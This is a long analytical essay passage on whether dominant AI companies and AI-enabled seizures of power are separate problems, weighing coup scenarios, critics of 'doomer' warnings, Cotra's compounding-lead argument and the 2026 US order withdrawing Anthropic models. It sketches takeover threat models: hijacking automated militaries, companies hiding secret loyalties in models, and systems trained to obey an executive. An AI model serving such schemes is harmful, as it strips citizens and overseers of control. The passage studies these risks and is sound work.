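Forethought discusses several routes to power, the most direct of which is through a military that has already automated much of its force. Someone who commands the automated systems, secretly controls them or hacks into them could use part of the force to seize power and keep the rest from intervening. This would not work while human soldiers still had to carry out the orders. Forethought expects competition between countries, particularly the United States and China, to push militaries to automate despite this risk.

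An elected leader might begin to seize power without soldiers, by removing the limits on his own power one at a time, usually by legal or nearly legal means. Political scientists call this backsliding. Davidson's example on AXRP is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. Such leaders normally need an ideology that a large coalition of human supporters can believe in. AI systems could take over surveillance, propaganda and administration, and they would be less likely to object and would not need an ideology.

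Backsliding could also become easier because the government would need its citizens less. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to become less accountable than those that depend on taxing the public. A government that got most of its revenue by taxing AI companies would have less reason to care whether ordinary people prospered, and a strike would do it little harm.

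The remaining route is a private army. Today it takes many people a long time to build a serious military force, and somebody would notice. If AI could design and manufacture weapons with hardly any human workers, a company or an official might build such a force in secret. In one scenario, a government tries to break up an AI company because of its monopoly power, and the chief executive responds with force.

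On AXRP, Filan asked why arms manufacturers have never staged a coup, since they make the fighter planes. Davidson was not aware of any case, and offered two explanations. The manufacturers would need soldiers to use the weapons, and soldiers are committed to the rule of law. Armies also buy from several manufacturers, who would all have to join the plot. Neither obstacle would remain if weapons operated themselves and one company's AI designed most of them. Davidson calls a corporate coup more speculative than the other scenarios because it has so few historical precedents. His closest example is an American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poor country, but the company still had to find an army willing to carry it out.

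### A president whose staff cannot refuse

Forethought's scenarios depend on AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2025. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) makes a related argument about AI tools that already existed or were only a few years away. In this October 2025 lecture, Alan Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota and used to work on national security at the Justice Department, argued that such tools could give a lawfully elected US president more control than any president has ever had.

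According to Rozenshtein, the real limit on presidents has been practical rather than constitutional. The executive branch has nearly three million employees, and the president cannot know what most of them are doing. Employees can delay an order, misread it or quietly resist, and many don't know what the president wants. When Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, won the 1952 election, President Truman predicted that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office and say, "'Do this! Do that!' And nothing will happen."

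Rozenshtein thinks AI could change this by applying the president's views across the government at once. An agency could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every memo against his likely wishes. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but such a model could in effect give him an opinion on wetland permits and organic food labelling, even if he had never thought about either. Officials would find it harder to say that they had misunderstood him, and their superiors could spot those who disagreed.

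Rozenshtein's evidence that this has begun comes from early 2025, when the Trump administration emailed federal employees offering them the option to resign. The Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model to sort their replies. It later used AI to judge whether employees' work was essential, based on their accounts of their week. Sorting emails is a long way from running a government, but officials could use the same software to look for signs of disloyalty.

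Since then, agencies have adopted much more AI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* reports that by April 13, 2026, the executive branch had listed 3,611 uses of AI, with 1,818 in operation or being tested. The list shows that AI tools are spreading, but it does not show that the president's control is spreading too, because it does not measure how many decisions officials have stopped making.

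Greater control would matter more if the president could also do more with it. Rozenshtein expects AI to expand presidential power through emergencies, propaganda, secret military operations and law enforcement. In law enforcement, for example, legislators often set harsh penalties because they assume officials will ignore minor offences. If cameras and software caught every driver who went one mile an hour over the limit, the law would become far more severe without any change to its text. A president could say he was only enforcing the law as Congress wrote it.

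None of this requires a coup. Rozenshtein argues that most of it fits within current constitutional doctrine, and warns of an autocracy that arrives "not through a coup, but through code". Powell and Thyne would not count it as a coup. Davidson would call it an executive coup if the president removed every check on his power, but he admits that it can be hard to tell when that has happened.

Rozenshtein's defence of bureaucratic resistance has an obvious weakness. People who voted for a president because of his policies may not see why an unelected official should be able to stall them, and an official who delays orders can block good ones as easily as bad ones. He usually gives no reasons, and voters can't remove him. This kind of resistance restrains a president without making him accountable, but it is valuable because it gives courts, legislators and voters time to find out what the president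 is doing and hold him to account.

### The case for two problems

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote about coups rather than competition law, and Rozenshtein wrote about the presidency. But their work supplies most of the premises for arguing that AI-enabled seizures of power and corporate market power are separate problems.

Forethought's list of potential plotters includes heads of state and military officials, and Rozenshtein writes about the US president. Neither compares these people with monopolists. A general has no customers or market share, so an antitrust court could not find that he had monopolised anything. Breaking up Google would not change the president's command of the army.

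A seizure of power also does a different kind of harm from a monopoly. Forethought calls a coup wholly illegitimate and warns that it could lead to atrocities. 80,000 Hours describes the harm of extreme power concentration as almost everyone losing a meaningful say in the decisions that shape their lives. These descriptions suggest that low prices would not repair the harm. If an electricity monopolist overcharges every household by $100, a court can order a refund that leaves the households roughly where they started. But if a junta cancelled elections and halved the price of electricity, its subjects would still have no say in how the country was run.

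This argument distinguishes coups from what antitrust judges usually look for. It is less effective against critics such as Narechania and Sitaraman, whose objections to monopolies go beyond prices.

Forethought argues that a coup might be permanent because a ruler with enough AI could withstand strikes, replace even the people who had helped him take over, and leave systems running that pursued his goals indefinitely. The contrast with monopoly is again an inference, though a fair one, since dominant technology companies often lose their position to a newcomer and a court can break up those that don't. But permanence is the hardest part of the argument to test. The AI systems might turn out not to share the ruler's goals, and Forethought acknowledges that foreign governments might still intervene if he controlled only one country.

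The main reason to treat the two problems separately is that a coup could happen even in a competitive market. Forethought says that even with several similarly capable AI companies, there would be a serious risk that an executive or senior official could use his position to seize power. It adds that the risk would be significantly higher with only one project, because no outsider would know enough to inspect its systems and the whole government would depend on them.

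These statements are compatible because competition helps against some plots more than others. It helps against a company that hides a loyalty in its models, since rivals may have the skill to find it and the army can buy some systems from other companies. It does much less against a president who openly demands obedient systems. Suppose he puts that demand in a military contract and five companies bid. A company that refuses will lose the contract to one that accepts, so competition may even make refusal harder. A monopolist could refuse more safely, because the president would have no other supplier. Forethought does not make this argument, but it follows from their view that a head of state could get loyal AI systems by using authority he already has.

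### A difference of degree

Someone who thinks there is only one problem can reply that a coup is the far end of a single scale, reached when nobody stops a company's power from growing. On this view, a company with a little market power can raise its prices, one with more can shape the law, and one with enough can ignore the law.

The safety researchers' own work gives this reply some support. 80,000 Hours begins its case by noting that over 800 million people now live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. It calls this concentration of power "a problem in its own right" and says that AI could make it much more extreme. It also expects wealth and political power to reinforce each other, because wealth buys influence and influence makes it easier to take over a government or a leading company. Whoever does so can then become richer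 and control what other people hear.

Forethought also allows for a gradual path to power, and thinks the most plausible plotter starts out wanting only a moderate amount. It mentions, but does not analyse, a company that grows so much faster than the rest of the economy that it ends up owning most of the country's resources, possibly without ever using violence or breaking a law. That company would begin as a monopolist and end as something very like a government, with no clear point at which it changed.

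Monopoly and seizure of power could be stages of one process and still need different treatment, because a gradual change can cross an important line. Someone who borrows a little more each month can still pay off the debt by spending less, until his income no longer covers the interest, and he may not notice the month when that happens. For a company, the line is the point at which it can safely ignore a court order.

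The reply also works better for companies than for governments, since neither an army officer nor a president needs a monopoly to seize power. Inequality might make either more likely to succeed, for instance by turning the public against democracy. But an ambitious president with an automated army could still seize power in a country with modest inequality and competitive markets.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America where elections continue and the candidate who offers the most generous material benefits wins. Voters are getting richer and are happy with the arrangement, while a few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and investments and influence what everyone else believes. Powell and Thyne would not count this as a coup, and an antitrust lawyer might struggle to find a consumer who felt worse off.

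## The case that warnings of catastrophe protect the largest companies

Some critics of monopoly think the real problem is market power, and that stories about superintelligence and catastrophe help AI companies gain or keep it.

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Another employee, Evan Hubinger, said that most of Anthropic's staff agreed with Coxon, and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at 10%. Days later, Amodei called for slower development of powerful models. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, the anti-monopoly writer Stoller (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was about to sell shares, which would make many of the people giving the warnings rich. He thought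 the more immediate danger was that the companies would decide how governments regulate them.

Writers on the left and the right shared his suspicion. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggested that the companies might want a slowdown because they were spending money so quickly. The conservative columnist Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, argued that AI companies benefit from alarm about AI.

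### From a warning to a protected market

A company that says it is building something godlike and dangerous also implies that it understands the danger better than anyone else. O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that this makes the builders look indispensable. Governments ask them for advice, and investors tolerate their lack of profits. The companies can also say that slowing down would be reckless because a less careful rival would build it first.

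O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman over concerns about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had no formal control over the board, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company dropped its talk of saving humanity as soon as it threatened profits. The episode shows a failure of accountability, since the board could not enforce its decision to dismiss Altman, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of warnings. Altman got his job back because his staff and his main funder wanted him, and they might have wanted him just as much if he had never mentioned extinction.

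Warnings can also lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Suppose every developer has to spend $5 million on safety tests before releasing a model. That would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but half for a start-up with $10 million. In *Monopoly Power Is the Elephant in the Room in the AI Debate*, von Thun (2023) warned that AI regulation without action on monopoly could drive smaller companies out of the market. His evidence was mostly analogy with app stores, online shopping and digital advertising, where a few companies had become strong enough to dictate terms. He did not name an AI company that a safety rule had ruined, and he did not oppose such rules. He thought they would work better if governments also separated the ownership of cloud services from that of models and gave public money to challengers.

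In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, the novelist and technology critic Doctorow (2026) thinks the companies that make models have too little market power and are desperate for more. Makers of AI gadgets told him at a trade fair that they could change chatbot suppliers with a click, so each model company has to keep paying for better models or lose its customers as soon as a rival overtakes it. The companies would love to agree to stop, but antitrust law forbids that, and Chinese open-weight models only four months behind would take their customers if they did. Doctorow argues that fear of superintelligence solves both problems, because a frightened government would permit the agreement and ban the Chinese models.

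His account of the market fits the OECD's finding that leading models keep their position for only a few months. He infers the motive from past behaviour, saying that Google and Facebook secretly rigged the advertising market, that Google pays Apple over $20 billion a year to stay out of search, and that large technology companies illegally agreed not to poach one another's engineers. These examples are a good reason to distrust big technology companies that ask to cooperate, though none involves OpenAI or Anthropic.

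The weakest part of this argument is Doctorow's claim that a government which accepted the danger would have to let the companies agree to stop competing. The government could instead set the limits itself and send its own inspectors. The law on such agreements is a separate dispute. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

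### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

O'Sullivan also complains that attention to hypothetical disasters comes at the expense of people AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements are monitored by software. The journal Nature made a similar argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* examines.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point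 scale. In one study they also seemed to lower the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.4 points out of ten, but a larger follow-up found no such effect. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

People seem able to worry about two things at once. But governments have limited time to draft laws, and a survey using five online headlines cannot measure how ministers spend it. On this point, O'Sullivan cites Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which concentrated on extreme risks, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed its strictest duties on developers of the largest models.

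The executive order is an awkward example, partly because President Trump had scrapped it months before O'Sullivan's essay appeared. Although the AI Now Institute agrees that existential worries often pushed material harms aside, it called the order a bright spot because it helped hold the government accountable for its own use of AI. The order also does little to support the fear that safety rules crush small companies, since a duty that applies only above a certain amount of computing power spares start-ups, even if it may do nothing for warehouse workers.

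### What a frightened company would ask for

Even if AI companies profit from warnings of catastrophe, the warnings may be true, just as a roofer who stands to gain from warning of a leak may be right about the roof. But the profit would give outsiders a reason to examine what the companies ask for and to seek a second opinion from people with no financial stake in the answer.

A company seeking protection from competition and a company that fears catastrophe would ask for many of the same things. Both would want the government to make their rivals slow down, the first to reduce its spending on the race and the second because it fears that stopping alone would put less careful companies in front. Both might also want limits on open-weight models, the first because free models undercut its prices and the second because nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have downloaded it. Doctorow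 is right that these requests would suit a cartel, but a company could make them for either reason.

The details of the rules a company supports help show whether it wants protection or fears catastrophe. A company seeking protection would want rules that burden newcomers, and preferably a say in who inspects it. A company that fears catastrophe has no reason to burden a start-up whose small model could not hurt many people, so it should accept rules that bind only the largest developers, itself included. It should also accept outside inspectors with the power to block its own releases. If a slowdown let it raise prices, it should be willing to give up the extra profit, since it wanted the delay.

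Frightening the public is also a risky way to seek protection. In the satirical essay *A short guide for an evil AI company*, Samin advises a company that wants to win the race to keep everyone happy, because voters who think the company might kill them could get Congress to shut it down. Even The Daily Wire, which concluded that Anthropic had manipulated the public to get more regulation, admitted that the warnings looked like self-sabotage. Still, the alarm did not prevent Anthropic's record share sale in November, which ABC News reported.

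### What the companies have supported

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, came close to testing whether AI companies' warnings of catastrophe were sincere. It would have required documentation and reviews from the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models. It offered them no protection from smaller rivals, but a company that feared catastrophe should have found something to like in it. According to the AI Now Institute, much of the industry fought it hard. OpenAI's Sam Altman had told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later he was lobbying against what the institute considered a minor safety provision. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then gave it lukewarm support, saying that the benefits probably outweighed the costs but that "we are not certain of this".

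Although a company can fear a catastrophe and still think a particular bill is badly written, OpenAI's opposition counts against its sincerity, and Anthropic's eventual support counts slightly in its favour. The institute also describes a later California bill, SB 813, that would suit a company seeking protection much better, because it would let companies certify their own models as safe and use the certificate to protect themselves from lawsuits. Support for a bill like that would be good evidence for the critics' view.

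OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 also weakens the critics' theory. If the company wanted its warnings to produce regulation, it would not be expected to fight the bill. The evidence better fits a different accusation, that executives talk about danger to look responsible and then oppose rules that would burden them. Such hypocrisy may help their companies keep their market power, but not by burdening small competitors.

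Election spending shows a similar split. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) describes super PACs (groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections) backed by OpenAI and the investment firm a16z that were trying to block state AI rules and punish the politicians who push for them. One of the industry's groups, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. Sludge (2026) reports that this group wants safety standards and wants states to remain free to set their own.

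Anthropic's donation is some evidence of sincerity, because it paid for a campaign for rules that would bind Anthropic. But it isn't conclusive, because a large company can comply with many different state laws more easily than a small one can, unless the laws exempt small developers. The two camps also disagree less than their slogans suggest. According to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, both support some safeguards. The article also quotes a spokesman who said that Anthropic's money could go only towards educating the public.

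Totals that combine spending by supporters and opponents of stricter AI rules can mislead. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterm elections. This is good evidence that the industry is trying to buy influence, but some of the donors were paying to defeat one another's candidates. Fortune (2026) cites a count showing that groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections, compared with $22 million by groups favouring lighter regulation.

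Lobbying records have the same limitation. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million. These sums don't show what the lobbyists asked for, and POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight.

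Some of the people who warn of catastrophe gain little or nothing from a company's success. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 because he felt he could not discuss AI safety freely while it paid him. Coxon may have kept shares in Anthropic, but accusing it of irresponsibility was unlikely to raise their value. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent saw a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. O'Sullivan would reply that wealthy donors paid for much of the research behind these fears and helped spread them through universities and governments. That may explain why the fears are so widespread, but it hardly explains why Torres takes the danger seriously and would like the companies to stop.

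### If the critics are right

If talk of catastrophe is mainly a way to protect profits, corporate market power is the problem and the predicted AI takeover is part of the companies' marketing. In that case, governments should enforce antitrust law, deal with the harms that exist now and refuse the companies special treatment.

But these critics are mostly arguing about AI that escapes human control, whereas a coup requires people who can control it. Forethought's warnings about coups are also bad publicity for frontier AI companies, since Forethought names their leaders among the likeliest plotters.

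The critics could be right that the technology is too weak for a coup. Doctorow calls a chatbot a "word-guessing program", and if AI never becomes more than that, nobody will replace an army with it. But that seems to describe the systems of 2026 poorly, and Stoller, who shares Doctorow's suspicion of the companies, concedes that AI is becoming more capable. Some of the political danger would remain even if progress stopped. O'Sullivan himself notes that facial recognition already identifies protesters and dissidents, and needs only "pattern matching at scale". The president Rozenshtein describes could use existing software to look for disloyal officials whether or not Altman believes his own warnings.

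The pursuit of superintelligence also does its own damage. Newport accuses OpenAI of releasing poorly contained AI agents because it was desperate to do well on a hacking test.

The worst case would be if the critics were right about the companies' motives but wrong to doubt what the technology can do. A few companies would then be allowed to stop competing and write their own rules while owning systems that could replace soldiers and officials.

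## Whether leading the AI market could become power over a government

A company that dominates the AI market has customers, but it doesn't command soldiers and police or collect taxes as a government does. If corporate market power and AI-enabled seizures of power are one problem, there must be some way for a company to use its market position to gain control of those powers.

Several writers have sketched how a lead in the AI market could become power over a government. The leading company uses AI to do its research and widens its lead over its rivals. It grows rich and buys influence. The government comes to depend on the company's taxes and software, and citizens whose work nobody needs lose the power to strike. The evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others, and the government could intervene at any of them.

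### How a lead of a few months could grow

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Claude were fairly interchangeable in June 2026, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. Cotra worries about how much of an advantage a few months' lead will give a company once AI does most of the research.

If one company is three months ahead of another and both improve at today's pace, the leader's model is better by three months of progress, which many customers wouldn't notice. If automating research then makes both companies improve ten times as fast, the follower is still three months behind, but the leader now makes two and a half years' worth of today's progress in that time, so the gap in ability has grown tenfold. If the leader automates its research first, it also speeds up first, and its lead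 grows to more than three months.

A large gap between AI companies would matter to governments because Cotra expects them to need AI to counter other people's use of it, much as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already need AI to find and repair the security holes that AI can discover, and Cotra expects auditors to need it against automated fraud and police against drones. While several companies have similarly capable systems, a government can use one company's system to guard against another's. If one company were far ahead, no other system would be good enough for this, and people might have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

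The company could then train its system to obey its chief executive and sell it to the army and the police. Cotra compares the result to a government run by foreign double agents. Or the company could keep the system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Either way, the company would have become dangerous by winning a commercial race, and the one-problem view depends on that link.

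Altman has apparently considered a similar scenario. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), relaying another outlet's report, describes an outcome in which one company becomes strong enough to shut out every competitor and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. He may only have been musing, but the scenario is harder to dismiss as an outsider's fantasy when the head of a frontier company lists it as a possibility.

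The gap between the leading AI companies and their rivals may currently look smaller than it is, because companies use new models internally before selling access to them. Selling access may also help keep the gap small, because rivals can train their own models on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. A leader that kept its best model to itself would deprive its rivals of those answers.

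80,000 Hours acknowledges that AI might speed up AI research only briefly, letting laggards catch up before any company gets too far ahead. Developers might also come to rely less on expensive training and more on letting a model compute for longer when it answers. Entering the market would then cost less, and the number of frontier companies could grow.

### Wealth and a government that needs the company

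In the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, Rose Hadshar uses an invented company, Apex AI, to describe how a company with a better model might gain authority over people. The better model does not itself give the company that authority.

In 2029, Apex's systems become as good at AI research as human scientists. Competitors, some of them in China, follow within months. The US government is alarmed and puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 AI companies pay most of the federal government's taxes. The president then tries to block a merger between Apex and a rival that would give the combined company control of 60% of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models forecast collapse and a Chinese victory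 if the merger fails, and the president's proposal quietly fails. By 2035 the executives don't need to seize the council by force, though they could.

An antitrust lawyer would recognise the turning point in this story as a merger case, which the president loses because the company under review supplies the evidence. The case never reaches court, so nobody defies a court order. The story therefore connects the literatures on market power and AI-enabled seizures of power better than most arguments that try to. However, Apex owes part of its success to the government's decision to create the council, not to its market share.

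Hadshar says that no company yet earns as much as 1% of world output, whereas the United States produces about a quarter. An AI company would therefore need to grow enormously to rival its own country. Hadshar considers a company that keeps a monopoly on advanced AI, earns trillions of dollars a year and grows faster than everyone else until it owns over 99% of the world's resources. How quickly a company could gain a large share of the economy depends heavily on growth rates. A company with 1% of world output that grew by 30% a year, while the rest of the economy grew by 3%, would take about twenty years to reach half of world output. If it doubled every year, it would take about seven.

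Seven years is long enough for a government to tax a company, regulate it or break it up, if the government still wants to. Hadshar also mentions "lots of complications" that make such growth less likely. But the company does not need to hoard its technology. Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that sells its AI to everyone and still captures almost all the economic benefit.

A leading AI company would probably gain influence over a government long before it owned the economy. AI companies spend millions of dollars on federal lobbying each quarter, which is very little for their size, and they could spend many times more. Hadshar imagines AI systems lobbying every member of Congress individually, offering money and expert help for the next campaign. It is unclear how well this would work. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions*, a forum post by a member of the research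 group EuroSafeAI, cites a British government study that found AI models more persuasive than expert canvassers in ordinary chats. But legislators who are persuaded to cast an unpopular vote still have to face their voters afterwards.

The same post gives a reason to doubt that money automatically turns into political power. It borrows the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds. People can convert one kind into another, as when a businessman funds a politician, but the kinds are often surprisingly independent. A powerful FBI official may find it hard to become rich or famous. Similarly, a rich company may find it hard to get soldiers to obey it unless it supplies them.

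Dependence on the company's systems is probably a more direct route to power over a government than wealth is. A government can survive a fall in tax revenue by borrowing, at least for a while. It would have much more trouble if the only company whose AI could defend the country's banks and power stations threatened to withdraw the service. Unlike a hospital that loses its appointment system, a government has no higher authority to complain to. The threat would work only if the company had a lead as large as the one Cotra fears, because a government with two or three adequate suppliers could switch.

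### Losing power without a plotter

The executives Hadshar describes act knowingly, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without anyone trying to take it, and without a sudden jump in what AI can do.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions on their side. One is explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy. The other, which nobody designed, is that economies, states and cultures need human beings to function. A government that neglects its schools and hospitals ends up with less productive workers and lower tax revenue, so it has a selfish reason to maintain them. As in Forethought's comparison with the resource curse, that reason disappears if AI companies pay most of the taxes. Citizens can still vote, but Kulveit and colleagues expect such a state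 to have little incentive to ensure those votes count.

Competition drives the process, because a firm that keeps its human staff when AI is cheaper and better will lose business to one that replaces them. Ministries, newspapers and armies face the same pressure. People might resist through politics, for example by voting for laws that protect their jobs. But companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to spend some of that profit on opposing those laws and changing public opinion. If they succeed, they replace more people and have more to spend. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a loss of influence that humanity cannot reverse.

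The EuroSafeAI post goes further and calls the automation of labour the main cause of concentrated power, which a decisive technical lead only amplifies. Workers currently receive about 55% of economic output. If AI does more of the work, a larger share goes to the owners of the machines, and ownership is much less evenly spread than the ability to work. The post argues that it doesn't matter much which company wins, because although fierce competition among AI developers might pass the gains on to chip makers or to firms that use AI, shareholders own those companies too.

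This argument supports the claim by critics of corporate power that economic power can turn into political power without soldiers or broken laws. But it also weakens their case, because market power is not the cause. Five competing AI companies would take away workers' bargaining power about as well as one would, and perhaps faster, because competition makes AI cheaper. Even perfect antitrust enforcement could therefore leave the process unchanged.

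The argument is also hard to test, since no country has yet stopped needing its people. The nearest comparison is with the oil states. Norway is a well-known exception to the resource curse, and it was a stable democracy before it found oil. The rich democracies now adopting AI look more like Norway than like a country that was ruled by a king when it found oil. The EuroSafeAI post mentions political scientist Adam Przeworski's observation that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen, but adds that Turkey makes this doubtful.

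That record is somewhat reassuring, but those countries grew rich while they still needed workers. Norway, too, has always needed its teachers and engineers. The record therefore comes from conditions that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear.

Hadshar is more hopeful about resistance than Kulveit and colleagues are. Most people stand to lose if power concentrates, including most of those who are powerful now, and voters, journalists and officials will fight hard to keep what they have if they can see what is happening. Governments could tax the owners of AI and share out the proceeds. Speed may be the deciding factor, because if the economy changes beyond recognition between elections, voters will be judging a situation that no longer exists.

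### What Washington did in the summer of 2026

The best evidence on whether a leading AI company can defy its government comes from June 2026, when the US government took Anthropic's most advanced models off the market.

The Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. By June 13, Anthropic had shut off both models for all its customers to make sure it complied. According to law firm Greenberg Traurig's note to clients, *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5 Claude Mythos 5*, the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic obeyed the order even though it called the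 problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on July 1, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Washington intervened again soon afterwards. Axios reports that fears about cyberattacks forced officials into "improvised regulation" twice that summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The government seems not to have needed a formal order in the OpenAI case. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, officials asked OpenAI to delay the model's release, and OpenAI did. Leicht adds that the companies comply partly because they fear worse if they refuse and partly because their own products have begun to alarm them.

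Anthropic, which Leicht calls the leading AI developer, withdrew its best products because of a letter it disagreed with. It was far from being able to ignore a court. Its market leadership gave it no power to resist, as one would expect if Big Tech market power and AI-enabled seizures of power are separate problems.

But the government gave up little by switching Fable 5 off. Its departments could work without the model, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. Giving the same order would be much harder if the tax office, the hospitals and the air force all depended on the model. The order also worked because Anthropic was selling the model. If a company took the other course that Cotra describes and kept its best system for internal use, that system would have no customers for the government to cut off, and officials might not know it existed.

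Leicht still expects the state to win, because AI needs large data centres, which nobody can hide, and huge investments, which the government can easily deter. US law on exports and defence production already gives a president the means to turn a private AI company into something close to a government body. A government that controls the most advanced AI could also use it to watch for anyone else trying to build such a system. Linch, one of Cotra's readers, similarly predicted in a comment that the government would partly or fully nationalise the companies and that the executive branch would decide what instructions their models follow.

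Leicht describes the government and the leading AI companies as growing dependent on each other. The government needs the companies to maintain its lead over China and support the stock market, and the companies will accept a good deal of government control to keep competing. Each could therefore hurt the other, but only by doing some harm to itself.

A government that can restrain companies may still choose not to. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports or punish anyone. Three months before the signing, the same administration had taken two models off the market. It still had the power to act, so presumably its aims had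 changed.

That ought to worry both sides of the dispute. Critics of corporate power can point out that the companies got the arrangement they would have chosen. Those who fear governments can reply that nobody required the Commerce Department to justify its June order. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected speech at risk. By Bovens's standard, the government held Anthropic to account in June only in a crude sense. It could impose consequences, but there was no proper exchange of reasons, and it was unclear who would hold the government to account for the decision.

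### A company, a president or both

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in November, gives a probability for each of the main ways in which a few people might take control. The overall estimate is about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future.

That 23% figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that someone solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would reduce the figure to about 12%. If AI systems don't do what their controllers intend, the controllers may lose power to the AI, which is a separate risk.

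Presidents and other national leaders account for most of the 23%. In the two likeliest scenarios, either an authoritarian state pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, or a democracy's elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of a company total only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government can notice its growing strength and step in. The 8% presumably excludes the partnership with an elected leader, since a company working with the leader doesn't need to get past the government.

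The events of June 2026 fit this reasoning well. But nonplus readily admits that the numbers rest on judgement. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The ranges are wide, and there is no record of past cases to check them against. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the percentages, but even the ranking depends on how quickly one expects a government to notice a company's lead. Someone who agrees with Cotra that a few months could be decisive should put the company's chances higher. Even 8%, or about one in twelve, is a high chance of a company's head taking control of the future.

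If nonplus is roughly right that most of the danger comes through people who already govern, Deogin's claim that the companies are the root of the danger is doubtful. An antitrust case against an American company would do nothing to stop a foreign autocracy from overtaking it, and would do little to restrain a president who could find another supplier.

A partnership between an elected leader and a company is harder to classify. The leader commands the army and can make a seizure of power look legal, while the company supplies AI that can do the work of officials and soldiers who might refuse. Neither could easily seize power alone, and the main obstacle to the company doing so, the government that should have stopped it, is now its partner. Market power matters here, unlike when a general plots by himself, because a company with a large lead would be a more useful partner and its rivals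 would be less able to detect what it had built into its systems. That lead would also put the company in a better position to refuse to take part.

Whether a leading AI company would refuse to help a government depends partly on what the government can do to it. A government that can take a company's best product off the market with a letter can restrain a company that has grown too powerful, but it can also offer to leave the product alone in return for help. If Leicht is right that the companies will accept a good deal of control to stay in the race, such a bargain is plausible. The Justice Department's antitrust lawyers would be poorly placed to object because they work for the president.

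## Whether more competition makes AI development more dangerous

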